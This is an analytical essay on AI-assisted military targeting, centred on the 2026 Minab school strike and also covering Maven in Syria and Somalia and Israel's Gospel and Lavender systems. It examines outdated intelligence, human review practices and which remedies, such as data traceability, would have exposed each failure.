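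Sources disagree on the death toll. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Iranian state media gave 168, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reported at least 175. Several sources put the number of children killed at about 120. Amnesty International UK could not speak directly to witnesses or victims' families because Iran had shut down the internet, which may partly explain why the totals differ.

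In September the UN mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, so the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the base next door. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither offered another explanation of how the missiles came to hit the school.

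### What unnamed officials have said

Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials speaking anonymously about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. They say the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to US commands, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used that entry to create the coordinates without checking it against recent images. The New York Times (2026) adds that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which might help explain why nobody had corrected the entry.

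A letter from 25 US senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), summarises press reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered this in a digital tool not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

In July, three sources told CNN that officials had also bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The senators' letter says the reported reason was "expediency". The warnings apparently concerned the age of the data, so no one would have learned from them that the building was a school.

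Bloomberg published a longer investigation in September. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the investigation cited officials familiar with the inquiry who described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The news reports are consistent with one another, but they may share sources who read the same draft report, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

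The inquiry's report reached senior Pentagon officials in April. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. No release has been reported since.

### Whether AI was to blame

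Early accounts mostly held that AI was not at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photos for target lists. The compound was a fixed target that had probably been on such a list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

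Albergotti's sources thought AI might have prevented the strike. Reviewers normally recheck targets in the last day or two before an attack. If they spot something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images in detail. But reviewers who never see the old image have little reason to suspect a change, and it is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison.

Bloomberg's account and that of Albergotti's sources largely address different questions, although they seem to conflict. The sources explain who got the label wrong, while the "heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems" that Bloomberg describes might help explain why nobody caught the mistake. Just Security suggests that if Maven or a similar tool took in the old DIA entry unchecked, the software would not have created the error but might have "laundered" it by giving it an air of analytical confidence. Völkerrechtsblog's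 *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) likewise argues that "human error" is too simple a description when software shapes what people see before they decide.

This is plausible and fits the experiments on overreliance, but it remains a hypothesis. To test it, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed for this target, whether the entry's date was visible, and how long anyone looked at it.

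Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are too old to describe the current software. They also have little bearing on Minab, where the reported mistake was in a database and not in the reading of an image.

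The Pentagon has continued to expand Maven. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, an internal memo set out a plan to make Maven a "Program of Record", which would secure long-term funding across the armed forces. People who know Palantir's plans told Albergotti that the company expects language models to do more of the planning. Albergotti saw no sign that Palantir or the military wanted to remove people from the decision to strike.

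### What would have exposed each failure

The table takes the reported failures as true and considers four remedies for each.

| Reported failure | An explanation of the model's output | Traceability of the data | More time | More staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as part of the base | Only if it named the old entry as the source | Yes, if it showed the entry's age | Only if reviewers compared old and new images | Probably, if they checked old entries |
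| An analyst's 2019 remark went into an unconnected tool | No | Only if it covered both systems | Unlikely | Unlikely, as new staff would face the same gap |
| Later reviews did not update the database | No | Yes, if it recorded each review and its outcome | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Officials bypassed warnings about old data | No | It had already exposed the problem | Yes | Yes, if they could stop the strike |
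| Staff trusted the label more because software displayed it (unconfirmed) | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Explaining the model helps least in this case. A faithful explanation of why software treated the building as military would have been that the DIA entry listed it as military. That helps only a reader who asks how old the entry is, and answering that question requires traceability.

Traceability does best, but it has limits. If the July reports are right, the system displayed warnings that the data were old, and people bypassed them. An armed force could instead make the software block a fixed target until a named person has compared the target's entry with a recent image. Officers could still override the block, but an investigator would know who had done so.

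There was probably time for such a check on fixed targets, like a naval base, because the senators say that the administration spent weeks planning the war. US and Israeli forces reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare images of each one, the whole list would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. Real checks may take several times longer, and some targets would have been moving.

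The case for more staff is harder to judge. ProPublica reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one before the Pentagon refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Such teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up "no-strike" lists of places such as schools (Michigan Public, 2026). A full team might well have found this school, since it appeared in Iranian business listings.

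But the database entry had been wrong for years before the 2025 cuts. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the civilian deaths in Iran. A larger team would have had more chances to notice the school, but someone had already noticed it in 2019, and that did not prevent the deaths.

The UN mission's legal finding also depends on what people knew. The mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, according to a Reuters report published by Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). A log of who saw the warnings, and when, would be much better evidence of what people knew than any account of a model's reasoning.

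### Maven in Syria and Somalia

An older case suggests that Maven can contribute to harm even when it detects something correctly. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts how Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

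The military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software still correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was inferring that the people inside were a threat. Even a perfect explanation of the detection would not have corrected that inference. Faster detection may also have left the commander less time to find out who was in the vehicle, though the public record doesn't settle this.

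Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Anyone who studied the strike before then would have counted it as a strike without AI.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017 after training its models on thousands of hours of local drone footage. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The head of Maven's integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts.

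The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so this comparison is between periods and can't separate the software's effect from everything else that changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes became more frequent. Monitoring may have changed too, since journalists tend to watch a growing campaign more closely.

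Suppose that 15 strikes a year killed six civilians before Maven arrived, and 45 strikes a year killed 18 afterwards. Civilian deaths would have tripled, but deaths per strike would have stayed at 0.4. Maven might have had no effect on the harm from each strike. Looser rules might also have made strikes more dangerous while Maven made them safer, or Maven might have caused the extra strikes by finding more targets.

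The Somalia analysis is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused more harm. It is more useful as a reply to officials who say AI makes strikes more precise, because they have not released the records that could support this claim.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza has drawn more attention than any other case before Minab. The two most important systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which reportedly marks people. The Israeli army has openly described the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day.

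The main account of Lavender is by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said the software rated almost everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90 percent of the labels were right. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

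The officers also said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They said the army sometimes allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each strike on a junior militant.

The army denied much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to the army, analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition and the army's own rules.

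Abraham's sources were anonymous, but they had used the system and described it in detail. The army described what its rules require, which could be accurate even if analysts ignored those rules under pressure. Its denial that the software predicts who is a militant directly contradicts the sources, and outsiders can't resolve the contradiction. The army could, since its computers presumably record how long analysts kept each file open and which other sources they consulted.

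On the officers' account, a better explanation of each score would have achieved little, because nobody can assess one properly in 20 seconds. People had chosen the acceptable error rate, the acceptable number of civilian deaths and the length of the check. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a US congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions. If the officers are right, Lavender is an example of this problem.

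### What these cases can show

Known cases can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often. Suppose outsiders learn of five mistaken strikes in a war. If they discover half of all mistakes, there were ten, and if they discover one in a hundred, there were 500. They also can't tell from those five failures how many mistakes the software prevented. When an analyst cancels a strike because Maven has shown people entering a building, there is no damage for journalists to investigate.

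Outsiders can also find some kinds of mistake much more easily than others. Anyone with access to commercial satellite images could see that the Minab building had become a school. If a neural network mistakes a farm truck for a launcher, the evidence is in classified video and logs, and the wreck may not reveal what went wrong. Data errors are therefore probably over-represented among the known cases, so Minab does not show that explanations of models rarely matter.

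Studying a random sample of strikes, including successful ones, would be far more informative than studying another famous failure. Independent reviewers with security clearance could compare what the software displayed with what was later found at the site, and publish only the totals. If the reviewers could recognise every mistake, 300 randomly chosen strikes without a mistaken target would suggest an error rate below about 1 percent, by the rule for clean test records. Comparing strikes of the same type with and without Maven would help show whether the software made a difference.

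Such a review requires someone to keep the records. According to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon has scrapped a database of civilian harm and cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine. The Pentagon is also developing an AI assistant to speed up civilian harm assessments, and this assistant will need to be tested against reliable records too.
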